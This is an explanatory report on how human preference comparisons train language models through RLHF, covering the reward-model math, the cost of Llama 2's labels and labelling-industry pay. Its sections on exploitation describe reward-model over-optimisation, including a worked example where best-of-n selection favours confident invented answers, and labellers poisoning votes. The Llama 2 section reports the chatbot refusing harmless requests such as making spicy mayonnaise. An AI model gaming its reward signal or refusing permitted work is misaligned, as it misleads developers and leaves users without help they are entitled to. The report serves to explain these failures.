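# Human preference data for training language models: what it costs and how it can go wrong

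## How human comparisons become a training signal

Human preference data consists of people's judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Each judgement is called a comparison, or preference label, and the person who makes it is a labeller, whether a paid worker, a hired expert or an ordinary user who clicks on the better of two replies. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these comparisons to shape how the models answer, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

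The statistics behind the method date from 1952, when Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a way of turning pairwise choices into scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the method to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) used it to train language models to summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to general requests and introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

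### Why developers ask for comparisons

A language model is first trained to predict the next word on pages from the internet. Ouyang and colleagues point out that this is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. To train a model to follow instructions this way, a developer needs some measure of a good answer that a computer can optimise. Some tasks have one, since software can check a sum or run a program against tests, but nobody has a formula for a clear explanation or a kind tone. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different chatbot. Most readers could pick a favourite, though there is no correct answer to check it against.

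Developers can also pay people to write good answers for the model to imitate, and many do so as a first step, but this requires writers who can produce such answers. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour without being able to demonstrate it. One such task was making a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip. Few people could control its joints by hand, but anyone can see which of two short clips looks more like a backflip.

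Training on human comparisons relies on an assumption that Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) state in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*: for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. They give an analogy from computer science, where finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take an enormous amount of computing, while checking a proposed trip takes very little. They also give exceptions. Judging whether "yes" is the right reply to a yes-or-no question is as hard as answering the question, at least when the reply comes without an explanation. Some outputs, such as raw machine code, are too technical for most people to judge without help. The case for human comparisons therefore weakens as it becomes harder for labellers to see what is good about an answer.

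Labellers could instead score each answer out of ten, but Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores, especially on the robot tasks. Comparisons also don't require a correct answer. The preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF.

### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

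Lambert uses the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence" as an illustration in *Lecture 2* of the same course. A language model picks its words partly at random, so running it twice on this prompt gives two answers. Answer A attributes the colour to Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Answer B mentions light and the atmosphere "and stuff", and concludes that it is basically just physics. A labeller chooses A, which adds one record to the database, consisting of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

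Some projects also ask labellers how much better the preferred answer is, though developers usually reduce the rating to a win or loss before training. To save reading time, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four answers yield 6 and nine yield 36.

The records then go into training the reward model. This is usually a language model whose final layer the developers have replaced, so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and answer instead of the next word. Write r(A) for the number it gives answer A. The Bradley–Terry formula converts two such scores into a probability:

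P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wide gap gives a probability close to 0 or 1. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 points to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, using the difference between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one will beat the other.

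Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising a loss, a penalty for poor predictions, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the half-trained reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.8. The gap is 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model predicts that 77 in 100 labellers would choose A. If the labeller chooses A, the loss is −log 0.77, or about 0.26 (using natural logarithms), and training widens the gap slightly. If the labeller chooses B, the loss is −log 0.23, or about 1.46, and training narrows the gap more than three times as strongly. If 100 people judged this pair and 77 picked A, the pushes to widen and narrow the gap would balance at about 1.2. The formula therefore represents disagreement among labellers as a small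 difference between scores.

Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry model a useful approximation and "not a law of nature". The model ranks all answers by a single score that combines accuracy, tone, length and safety. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce their choices.

In the last stage the language model answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person reads these answers. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts in this stage without a single human label. Most versions also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model's starting point:

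reward = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the probability that the model in training writes y in response to x, π₀ is the same probability for the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under the original model loses about 2.3β points. The penalty keeps the language model's answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

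### Why labels are needed in volume, and why they age

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. The labeller who preferred answer A may have valued its accuracy, its greater length or the impressive term "Rayleigh scattering", and the record doesn't show which. Training can separate the effects of accuracy and length only with many comparisons in which the two vary separately. Each added comparison also helps less as the dataset grows. Stiennon and colleagues found that, between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, each doubling of the data raised their reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1%.

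As training changes the language model, it begins to write answers unlike those the labellers saw, and a reward model is least reliable on unfamiliar text. Developers therefore want on-policy data, meaning comparisons between answers from the current version of the model or a closely related version. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the rule by which a system acts, here the language model itself.) When Christiano and colleagues instead trained a system to play the video game Pong using only comparisons gathered at the beginning, in some runs it learned to avoid losing points but not to try to win any, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies.

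The evidence for language models is thinner. Lambert treats on-policy data as important for RLHF but concedes that the need for it "is not well documented", and most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT came from versions of the model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. To the extent that the need is real, developers have to buy new comparisons for each substantially new model.

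### Noise, bias, exploitation and dishonesty

Complaints about preference data often run together four problems that have different causes and different remedies.

Noise means errors with no consistent direction. A tired labeller may misread an answer or press the wrong button, but these mistakes favour each answer equally often. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a person responds at random. On that assumption, an answer that everyone prefers still wins 95% of its comparisons, so the ranking doesn't change. Collecting more labels averages out the errors, so noise mainly adds to the cost of labelling.

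Bias means errors that consistently go in one direction. Suppose labellers shown two equally good answers pick the longer one 60% of the time. The reward model will then learn to add about 0.4 points to the longer answer's score, since log(0.6/0.4) is roughly 0.4. Collecting a hundred times as many labels will only make the estimate of that mistaken 0.4 more precise, because the basic formula has no separate term for bias. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, notes that failing to model labellers' systematic bias can lead to poor inferences about what they want. A developer has to change the instructions or the labellers, or correct for length during training.

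A language model can exploit its reward model in training even when every labeller is careful and honest. A reward model is an approximation fitted to a limited set of answers, and it will overrate some answers that nobody has judged. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, whatever the reason for their scores, so this can happen without any intent to cheat. The result is over-optimisation, which means training so hard against a reward model that its score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), answers typically improve by people's own preferences as the score rises, but after an initial period they often begin to get worse. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised model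 still scores well on new prompts, but the reward model's score no longer tracks what users want.

Labellers can corrupt preference data deliberately. Someone who wants a chatbot to recommend a particular product could vote for every answer that mentions it, however poor. These poisoned labels look like any others in the database, and the loss gives them the same weight. A worker who clicks at random to finish sooner is also cheating, but this adds noise because random clicks tend to cancel out, while votes with a common aim add up. The defence against dishonest labelling is to check who is voting and look for suspicious patterns, but these checks don't correct an honest labeller's preference for long answers.

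### How selection magnifies a small bias

These problems compound each other because training selects for high scores. The simplest form of selection is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the highest-scoring one is kept. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses this method to study the effect.

A hypothetical model writes three kinds of answer. 89% are ordinary, with a true quality of 5 out of 10, 10% are good, with a quality of 8, and 1% are confident inventions, with a quality of 3. The reward model scores the first two kinds correctly but gives the inventions a 9, because labellers rarely checked the facts and liked the confident tone. Averaged over all the model's answers, the error is tiny, with a mean score of 5.34 against a mean quality of 5.28. The calculation for picking the highest-scoring of n answers is as follows.

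| Answers sampled (n) | Chance that the winner is an invention | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.34 | 5.28 |
| 4 | 4% | 6.16 | 5.92 |
| 16 | 15% | 7.68 | 6.79 |
| 64 | 47% | 8.47 | 5.63 |
| 256 | 92% | 8.92 | 3.38 |

Selecting the highest-scoring answer improves quality with up to 16 samples, because it finds the good answers. Beyond that, it increasingly picks answers with made-up content. At 256 samples, the score is at its highest but the quality is well below that of an answer picked at random, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress and miss the decline.

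Random error can do similar damage. With a finite number of labels, some answers score too high by luck, and picking the highest-scoring answer favours them. Reinforcement learning can also optimise much further than best-of-n. In settings such as summarisation, OpenAI typically optimised as far as best-of-n would with an n of about 60,000 before true quality began to fall. Careful measurements of the effect were long scarce, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes to the expense of collecting human preference data.

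### Expensive, slow and exploitable

People often describe human preference labels as expensive, slow and exploitable. The cost depends heavily on what people have to judge. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, but their labellers were watching clips one or two seconds long. For language models, Lambert describes costs of hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Speed varies too. A contractor judged a pair of the short clips in three to five seconds, while Lambert says a typical contract for language-model data might deliver weekly batches over six weeks. The labels are exploitable because a model in training can drift towards overrated answers and because voters can lie.

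This report uses eight cases to test each part of the claim. Meta's purchases for its Llama 2 model and the labelling industry's prices and working practices cover cost and time. Studies of how often labellers disagree, and of their preference for long and confident answers, help separate noise from bias. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 and a disputed experiment on misleading answers cover exploitation by the model during training, while planted votes on the public ranking site Chatbot Arena cover dishonest labellers. The last case is AI feedback, which examines which of these problems disappear when a language model replaces the human labeller.

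## Llama 2: what more than a million comparisons cost in money and time

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models that most companies could download and build into their own products. Meta trained the chatbot versions, called Llama 2-Chat, partly on comparisons bought through labelling companies. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the purchase in unusual detail. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, from conversations that averaged 3.9 turns (a turn is one message from the labeller and one reply from the model). OpenAI's public dataset of comparisons between summaries had 176,625, and Anthropic's two public datasets had about 166,000 in total.

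Training methods have changed a good deal since then. According to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), developers in 2022 and 2023 used a single sequence of written examples, a reward model and reinforcement learning, whereas in 2026 they train many specialist models and merge them. Llama 2 is still a useful historical case because developers now publish much less about their labelling. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documents of six model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, and criticised the recent ones for not disclosing how the companies collected human feedback.

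### What a labeller did

Candidates had to pass four tests, which covered grammar, reading, sensitive topics, grading answers and writing replies. The grading test had 31 questions, and candidates had to agree with Meta's staff on more than 26 to pass. A test like this screens out careless workers, which reduces noise. It also selects people who share the staff's taste, so any bias in that taste would enter the data with few labellers to contradict it.

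Each comparison then went as follows:

1. The labeller wrote a message to the model. In safety work, this was often an attempt to provoke a harmful reply.
2. Two different versions of the model each wrote a reply, with varied settings for how randomly they picked their words.
3. The labeller chose the better reply according to Meta's written criteria.
4. The labeller rated the chosen reply as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure".
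5. In safety work, the labeller also recorded whether each reply was safe.

In a longer conversation, the chosen reply traditionally becomes part of the conversation and the labeller writes the next message, as Lambert explains.

Meta gave labellers separate instructions for helpfulness and safety because the two can conflict. Detailed directions for making a bomb, for example, might help the person who asked but are unsafe. Meta also trained a separate reward model for each aim. In 18% of the safety comparisons only the preferred reply was safe, in 47% both replies were safe, and in 35% neither was. The safety data reflects company policy as well as labellers' choices, because Meta left out every comparison in which the labeller had preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one. Meta's reason was that people would also prefer safer replies.

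This procedure made each comparison fairly laborious. The InstructGPT labellers had ranked several answers to each prompt, but Meta asked for only one pair per prompt to make the prompts as varied as possible. Every comparison therefore needed a new message. Replies averaged 234 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so a labeller read roughly 350 words across the two replies before choosing.

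The weekly batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as more labellers joined and the existing ones became faster. The last three batches contain 45% of the total. Assuming five minutes per comparison, which is not a figure from Meta, the first batch would have occupied about 12 people for a 40-hour week and the last about 520. The whole collection would have taken about 118,000 hours.

### Why each new version needed fresh labels

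Meta produced five successive versions of the model with RLHF. Labellers compared replies from the latest models, and Meta retrained the reward models on the enlarged dataset, then used them to train the next version. For most of the project, Meta trained the model on answers selected by best-of-n sampling. Towards the end, it added reinforcement learning.

Each improvement changed the kind of text the model wrote. Suppose an early version often goes off topic. Labellers mark those replies down, the reward model learns to penalise them, and the next version stays on topic but adds needless warnings to every answer. If few of the earlier replies contained such warnings, the reward model has little basis for scoring them until labellers compare new replies that do.

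Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" unless it is trained on examples from the new version of the chat model. They cite earlier research for this and do not give a rate of decline for Llama 2. They checked for over-optimisation by comparing their reward models' scores with those of a more general reward model trained on public datasets. The scores had not diverged, and they suggest that the regular updates may have helped. This is an untested hypothesis, and testing it would require a version of the model trained without the updates.

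Old labels still had value, however. Meta trained its final helpfulness reward model on the helpfulness comparisons from every batch, including the earliest. It also mixed in public datasets, many of them built from other companies' models, and found that they did no harm. A developer has to keep adding labels because the old ones stop covering the model's current behaviour, but can keep using the old ones too.

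Collecting labels took longer than the reinforcement learning that used them. One step of reinforcement learning on the largest model took about 330 seconds, and Meta ran between 200 and 400 steps, or about 18 to 37 hours in total. A batch of comparisons took a week to collect. While collecting a batch, Meta had both the new version and the previous one answer the labellers' prompts, which also showed, at no extra cost, whether the new version was better.

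### From $25 million to $8 million

Meta did not publish what it paid for the comparisons. The best-documented estimate comes from Nathan Lambert, who wrote the textbook and lectures cited earlier and started the RLHF team at the AI company Hugging Face. In *RLHF 201*, a January 2024 interview on the Latent Space podcast, he said that people outside Meta don't know exactly what the work cost or how long it took.

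In Interconnects' *Llama 2*, a newsletter post written for the model's release, Lambert estimated that the preference data cost about $25 million in one place and $20 million in another, assuming Meta paid roughly the market rate. Within days, he lowered the estimate to about $8 million in Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*. He had treated every comparison as a new prompt, when one starting prompt led to about four turns, and this made the purchase look much larger than it was.

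The corrected figure of $8 million doesn't exactly match that explanation. Dividing $20 million or $25 million by four gives $5 million or about $6.3 million. In a note added to the original post, Lambert describes the error as a factor of two, which would give $10 million to $12.5 million. The $8 million figure lies between these results and is best treated as a rounded judgement about market prices.

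Dividing $8 million by 1,418,091 comparisons gives about $5.64 each. If labellers chose between two replies at every turn, the dataset contains about 364,000 conversations, and each one cost about $22.

In Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025* (2025), Lambert estimates that each comparison costs $5 to $20, which would put Llama 2's comparisons at between $7 million and $28 million. He also guesses that all of Llama 2's post-training, meaning the work done after the initial training on next-word prediction, cost between $10 million and $20 million, including staff. Spending $28 million on comparisons alone would exceed that total, so the two estimates are consistent only if the price per comparison was towards the lower end of the range.

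*The Economics of Alignment*, a blog post, gives a far lower price of $0.30 to $0.67 per comparison. Its figures are based on prices for simple labelling tasks and leave out project management and quality control. Meta's labellers had to pass four tests, write their own prompts and hold conversations with the model, so this price is probably too low for Llama 2.

| Source of the price | Price per comparison | Cost of 1,418,091 comparisons |
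|---|---|---|
| Interconnects, original estimate (2023) | $14–18 | $20–25 million |
| Interconnects, corrected estimate (2023) | about $5.64 | about $8 million |
| Interconnects, general price range (2025) | $5–20 | $7–28 million |
| *The Economics of Alignment* | $0.30–0.67 | $0.4–1.0 million |

The highest total is about 65 times the lowest. Every row uses the same number of comparisons, so all of the uncertainty comes from the price. Lambert's $8 million is a reasonable central estimate because he has bought such data and his figure allows for how the labellers worked, but nobody outside Meta has been able to check it against an invoice.

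### Labels compared with computing

The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Touvron and colleagues report that its initial training took 1,720,320 GPU-hours, each being one specialised chip running for one hour. Meta published no price for these GPU-hours either. Dataku's *The real cost of training Llama 2*, another blog post, estimates that each cost Meta $0.85 to $1.10 and gives Amazon's cloud rental price as $3.06.

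At the rental price, the initial training of the largest model would have cost $5.3 million, and Lambert's estimate of $8 million for the labels is about one and a half times that. At Meta's own estimated cost, the training would have cost between $1.5 million and $1.9 million, and the labels at least four times as much. If Lambert's estimate is right, the labels cost more than the training at any price below $4.65 per GPU-hour.

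This comparison somewhat overstates the labels' share, because Meta used the same labels for chat models of every size. Initial training for the four sizes took 3,311,616 GPU-hours, which would cost $10.1 million at the rental price and between $2.8 million and $3.6 million at Meta's own estimated cost. The labels therefore cost less than rented computing but more than twice as much as computing on Meta's own chips. None of these totals includes failed experiments, the chips used for RLHF or the salaries of Meta's researchers. In the Interconnects follow-up, Lambert estimated that the entire project cost $20 million to $45 million, which would make the labels between 18% and 40% of the total.

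Llama 2 may not have been unusual in this respect. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimates that industry spending on labelling in 2024 was about 3.1 times the computing cost of training the leading models. This estimate depends on the labelling companies' revenues, which the next section covers.

Whether the comparisons were expensive also depends on the alternative, which was to pay people to write answers. Meta began that way and stopped after 27,540 answers. Its researchers examined 180 examples and found that the model's own answers were often as good as the labellers', so they moved more of the labelling effort to comparisons. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that the project needed "significant computational and annotation resources", but they also call reinforcement learning "highly effective, particularly given its cost and time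 effectiveness". They argue that a model trained only on written answers can't exceed its best writers and also learns the mistakes of its worst ones.

### More near ties as the model improved

Over the 14 batches, labellers rated a sharply rising share of pairs "negligibly better/unsure" and a falling share "significantly better". Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the model's progress, because it is harder to choose between two good replies. Meta also asked for simple prompts at first and more complex ones later, so the model's improvement may not explain the whole trend.

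Near ties are much harder for a reward model to learn from. Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch and tested how often its reward models predicted the labeller's choice. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Labeller's rating of the chosen reply | Helpfulness reward model, on helpfulness comparisons | Safety reward model, on safety comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
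| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

On near ties, both reward models did only slightly better than chance. This isn't necessarily a failing, because no reward model can reliably predict one labeller's choice on a pair that divides labellers evenly. Meta later had three people judge each pair of replies from competing chatbots, and they agreed least when the two chatbots were about equally good. Their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

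The reward model's overall accuracy on helpfulness was only 63.2%, which shows that many of the pairs were close. Even if every other pair in the test had been a near tie, no more than a third could have been rated "significantly better", or the average would have been higher. The same model was right 72.0% of the time on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was right on only 58.6% of Meta's.

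Near ties also raise the price of useful information. A labeller has to read both replies even when neither is clearly better, so a close call takes at least as long as an easy one. Touvron and colleagues stress that accuracy on clearly different replies matters most for improving the chatbot. If each comparison costs $5.64 and one pair in five has a clear winner, each clear judgement costs about $28, or about $56 if only one pair in ten does. For its next generation of models, Meta filtered out pairs with similar replies before training the reward model, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

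The strength ratings offered a way to get more out of each comparison. The standard loss treats a narrow win and a clear one identically. Meta added a margin, m, that depended on the labeller's rating:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

In one version, m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for a near tie. In the earlier example of two scores 1.2 apart, a rating of "significantly better" would raise the loss from about 0.26 to about 1.95, which pushes the reward model to move the scores much further apart. The margin raised overall accuracy only slightly, from 62.5% to 62.9%. Accuracy on clear pairs rose from 79.1% to 80.7%, while accuracy on near ties barely changed.

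Meta trained reward models of different sizes on the data available after each batch. Their accuracy was still rising when the collection ended, even though a growing share of the comparisons were near ties. Touvron and colleagues conclude that more labelling would have improved the reward models further and that, other things being equal, a better reward model leads directly to a better chatbot.

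Lambert disputes how far that last step can be trusted. In the Interconnects follow-up, he argues that over-optimisation remains a risk as long as reward models are right only 65–75% of the time. As an example, he says Llama 2-Chat refused to answer harmless questions, such as how to make spicy mayonnaise or how to "kill" (stop) a computer process. He also cites Meta's finding that the model could refuse up to 27% of borderline requests. Meta concedes that its safety training sometimes went too far. More comparisons made the reward models more accurate but didn't guarantee that users would like the resulting model.

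### How a labelling contract runs

Meta's figures don't show the preparation that preceded the 14 weekly deliveries. Lambert describes how a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, usually proceeds. That sum would buy about 89,000 comparisons at $5.64 each, nearly the same number that Meta received in its first four weeks, or 25,000 at $20 each.

The developer first has to find a labelling company with room for the work. These companies have a limited supply of suitable workers and favour large orders and well-known customers, so a new developer may have to wait. Some offer discounts on the first batches to win customers. Standard contracts often forbid the developer to publish the data it buys. Some labelling companies have delivered the agreed data only after customers threatened legal or financial action.

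The two sides then agree on instructions, which can run to many pages of priorities and awkward cases. The developer also has to book the labellers, weeks ahead for subjects in high demand such as mathematics and programming. If its new model is late, it can't always postpone the labelling, because the labelling company has already assigned those workers to other projects.

The batches grow over the six weeks of deliveries, and the early weeks are mainly for calibration. The developer checks where labellers have misread the instructions and asks for changes. Lambert says in a lecture that developers throw out much of the first batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the team hopes to see the data improving its model. Meta had its own reason to check early deliveries, because it had found that written answers from different labelling companies led to markedly different results.

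Discarding early batches wastes a larger share of the time than of the money. Meta's first four batches took up 29% of the collection period but contained only 6% of the comparisons. Throwing them all away would have wasted about $500,000 of the $8 million total, at Lambert's price, and delayed the project by a month.

The need for fresh comparisons puts the developer under pressure in the remaining weeks. It must already have working software to train on each delivery, test the result and give the labellers an improved model. Without that software, it may spend the last weeks collecting comparisons of replies from a model it has no confidence in, and they may be stale by the time it can use them. Lambert thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of such data never contributes to a finished model. He adds that written answers are easier to buy because they don't depend on the current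 model's output and so don't have to arrive at a particular time.

### What developers have disclosed since

Meta published much less detail about the data for Llama 3, released in 2024. Its model card, a short public description of the model, lists "over 10M human-annotated examples" in the data used after initial training. That is about seven times the number of comparisons behind Llama 2, though an "example" could be a written answer as well as a comparison. The card gives no cost. At $5.64 each, 10 million examples would cost about $56 million, but this assumes that every example was a comparison of the same kind, which is doubtful.

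In the 2025 Interconnects post, Lambert guesses that post-training for Llama 3.1, an update released later in 2024, cost more than $50 million. He assumes that it used a similar amount of preference data to Llama 2, and attributes much of the increase to larger models and a post-training team of about 200 people. Post-training can be expensive even without human labels. Lambert estimates that Tülu 3, a project at the Allen Institute for AI, the research organisation where he works, cost over $1 million although it bought no human data. Such projects use AI feedback, which he estimates costs less than a cent per label.

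Public datasets have not made up for the companies' lack of disclosure. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with all of its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. The largest recent releases of human comparisons are the HelpSteer datasets from the chipmaker NVIDIA.

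## The paid labelling industry in 2025 and 2026: prices and careless work

Meta bought its comparisons for Llama 2 from labelling companies. These companies recruit the workers, assign and check the tasks, and keep part of what the developer pays. By 2026 their combined annual revenue was in the billions of dollars. Developers rarely disclose what they spend on human data, so most estimates start from these companies' sales.

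### Who sells human data and what they sell now

SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, describes two kinds of labelling company. Outsourcing firms such as Appen, TELUS Digital and Sama typically employ or contract workers to serve a client. Platforms such as Scale AI and Mercor offer individual tasks and projects to large pools of people online. Big technology companies use many suppliers at once, and SOMO linked Google and Microsoft to 15 each.

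Scale AI had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, according to a Bloomberg report that Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang quote in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. In mid-2025 Meta made a deal with Scale worth about $15 billion and hired its chief executive. Other developers then scrambled to secure their own data supplies, according to host Nathan Labenz in *The Data Factory*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with the head of Labelbox, a rival of Scale.

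Surge AI is less well known than Scale but probably sold more in 2024. *Mercor versus Scale and Surge*, a note from Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, puts Surge's revenue that year at $1.2 billion, from about 12 leading AI laboratories, and its workforce at about 50,000 contractors.

Mercor has grown fastest. It began in 2023 as a recruitment service for software engineers and turned to training data when AI developers kept asking it for professionals. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that $614 million came from companies that build large general-purpose models. In November 2026 its chief executive announced a new investment of $750 million that valued Mercor at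 $20 billion (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Handshake, originally a job site for graduates, has also moved into AI training, which brings in annualised revenue of nearly $1 billion, according to Hornstein and Weinberg in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*.

Annualised revenue usually means a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it can be far above what customers paid over the year. Sacra's *Mercor* gives the company's annualised revenue as $760 million at the end of 2025, but The Information's figures imply that it took in only about $361 million that year. Sacra's estimate of $3 billion for October 2026 is also annualised and may likewise be far above the year's revenue.

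All of these totals include work other than comparisons. According to Sacra's *Handshake's move to own labeling infrastructure*, Handshake's customers still send batches of model answers for workers to rank, but they also ask the workers to write better answers or flag failures. Professionals now write rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer), ideal answers to go with them, and requests designed to make the newest models fail. Mercor has organised teams of lawyers, consultants and bankers to role-play the staff of an invented company and produce a hundred or more of its documents, which later serve as the setting for difficult tasks. It also bought Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI systems to practise in.

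Labelbox's chief executive, Manu Sharma, said in the Cognitive Revolution interview that developers once tried to collect experts' reasoning step by step, but people found it hard to write down how they think. He said developers now want a problem and a reliable way to grade the solution, and they let the model work out how to solve it. Judging which of two answers is better is still part of this business, but its share of the revenue is unknown.

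### Advertised pay, actual earnings and the developer's bill

Reports about pay cite three different amounts: the advertised hourly rate, the worker's actual earnings, and the price the labelling company charges the developer.

Advertised rates are the easiest prices to find. AITraining.jobs, which collects listings from the platforms' public job boards, found 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. The table, from the site's *The AI Training Rate Card*, shows the lowest and highest median rates among the platforms in each of five fields.

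| Field | Lowest median hourly rate | Highest median hourly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 (Invisible) | $180 (Handshake AI) |
| Law | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | $141 (IXO) |
| Finance and accounting | $18 (Volga Partners) | $180 (Surge AI) |
| Software and IT | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | $110 (IXO) |
| English-language roles | $12 (OpenTrain AI) | $160 (Alignerr) |

Pay varies between platforms partly because some recruit mainly in poorer countries. Even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised more than four times the rate of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. Individual offers can be higher still. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, reports advertised rates of $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120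 for software engineers.

A job listing doesn't show how many people are hired or how many hours they work. According to earlier company disclosures collected by Sacra, Mercor pays contractors more than $85 an hour on average and more than $2 million a day in total. It has at least 30,000 active contractors a week. These figures work out to about $470 per contractor per week, or five and a half hours' work at $85 an hour. The estimate is rough because the figures are minimums and may date from different months, but it suggests that many of Mercor's experts earn a high hourly rate for only a few hours a week.

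The top rates are also unusual at Labelbox, another labelling platform. The company said, either to the technology news site ForkLog or to an outlet ForkLog draws on, that about 20% of its contractors earn over $90 an hour and nearly 10% earn over $120.

General workers earn much less. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers and contractors, and the non-profit TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds also spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they received any pay for that time. A worker who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight hours unpaid makes less than $12 an hour overall.

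Labelling companies keep part of what developers pay, and their share may grow. Sacra estimates that 60–70% of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors, and Handshake gives the same range for its own market. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, puts Mercor's gross margin at 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor expects it to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% by 2030. The company attributes the expected rise to its size and a changing mix of products, so its margin could grow without a cut in hourly pay.

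If workers receive two-thirds of what the developer pays, a worker who earns $85 an hour costs the developer about $128 an hour. If each comparison takes five minutes, as in the earlier estimate for Llama 2, the cost per comparison would be as follows.

| Worker's hourly pay | Developer's hourly price | Price of a five-minute comparison |
|---|---|---|
| $15 (median in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey) | $22.50 | $1.88 |
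| $85 (Mercor's average) | $127.50 | $10.63 |
| $300 (Surge AI's median for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents) | $450 | $37.50 |

Lambert's range of $5 to $20 per comparison would correspond to pay of $40 to $160 an hour on the same assumptions, which fits skilled workers better than the general workforce. Checking two long legal arguments would more realistically take an expert half an hour than five minutes, which would raise the price further.

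### Did labelling cost three times as much as computing?

Zhu and Kang's figure of 3.1 for 2024 is the ratio of two totals. For labelling, they added up revenue estimates for major sellers, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. For computing, they added up the reported cost of training six prominent models released that year: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2.

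The two totals cover different things. The labelling total includes everything the sellers' customers bought, and some sellers, such as Labelbox, also supply ordinary businesses that want models for their own tasks. The total also includes data for experiments, for models that were never released and for models released the following year. The computing total covers only the final training runs of six models. Zhu and Kang's notes say it leaves out the cost of building data centres and of earlier research, and developers usually run many smaller experiments before a final run.

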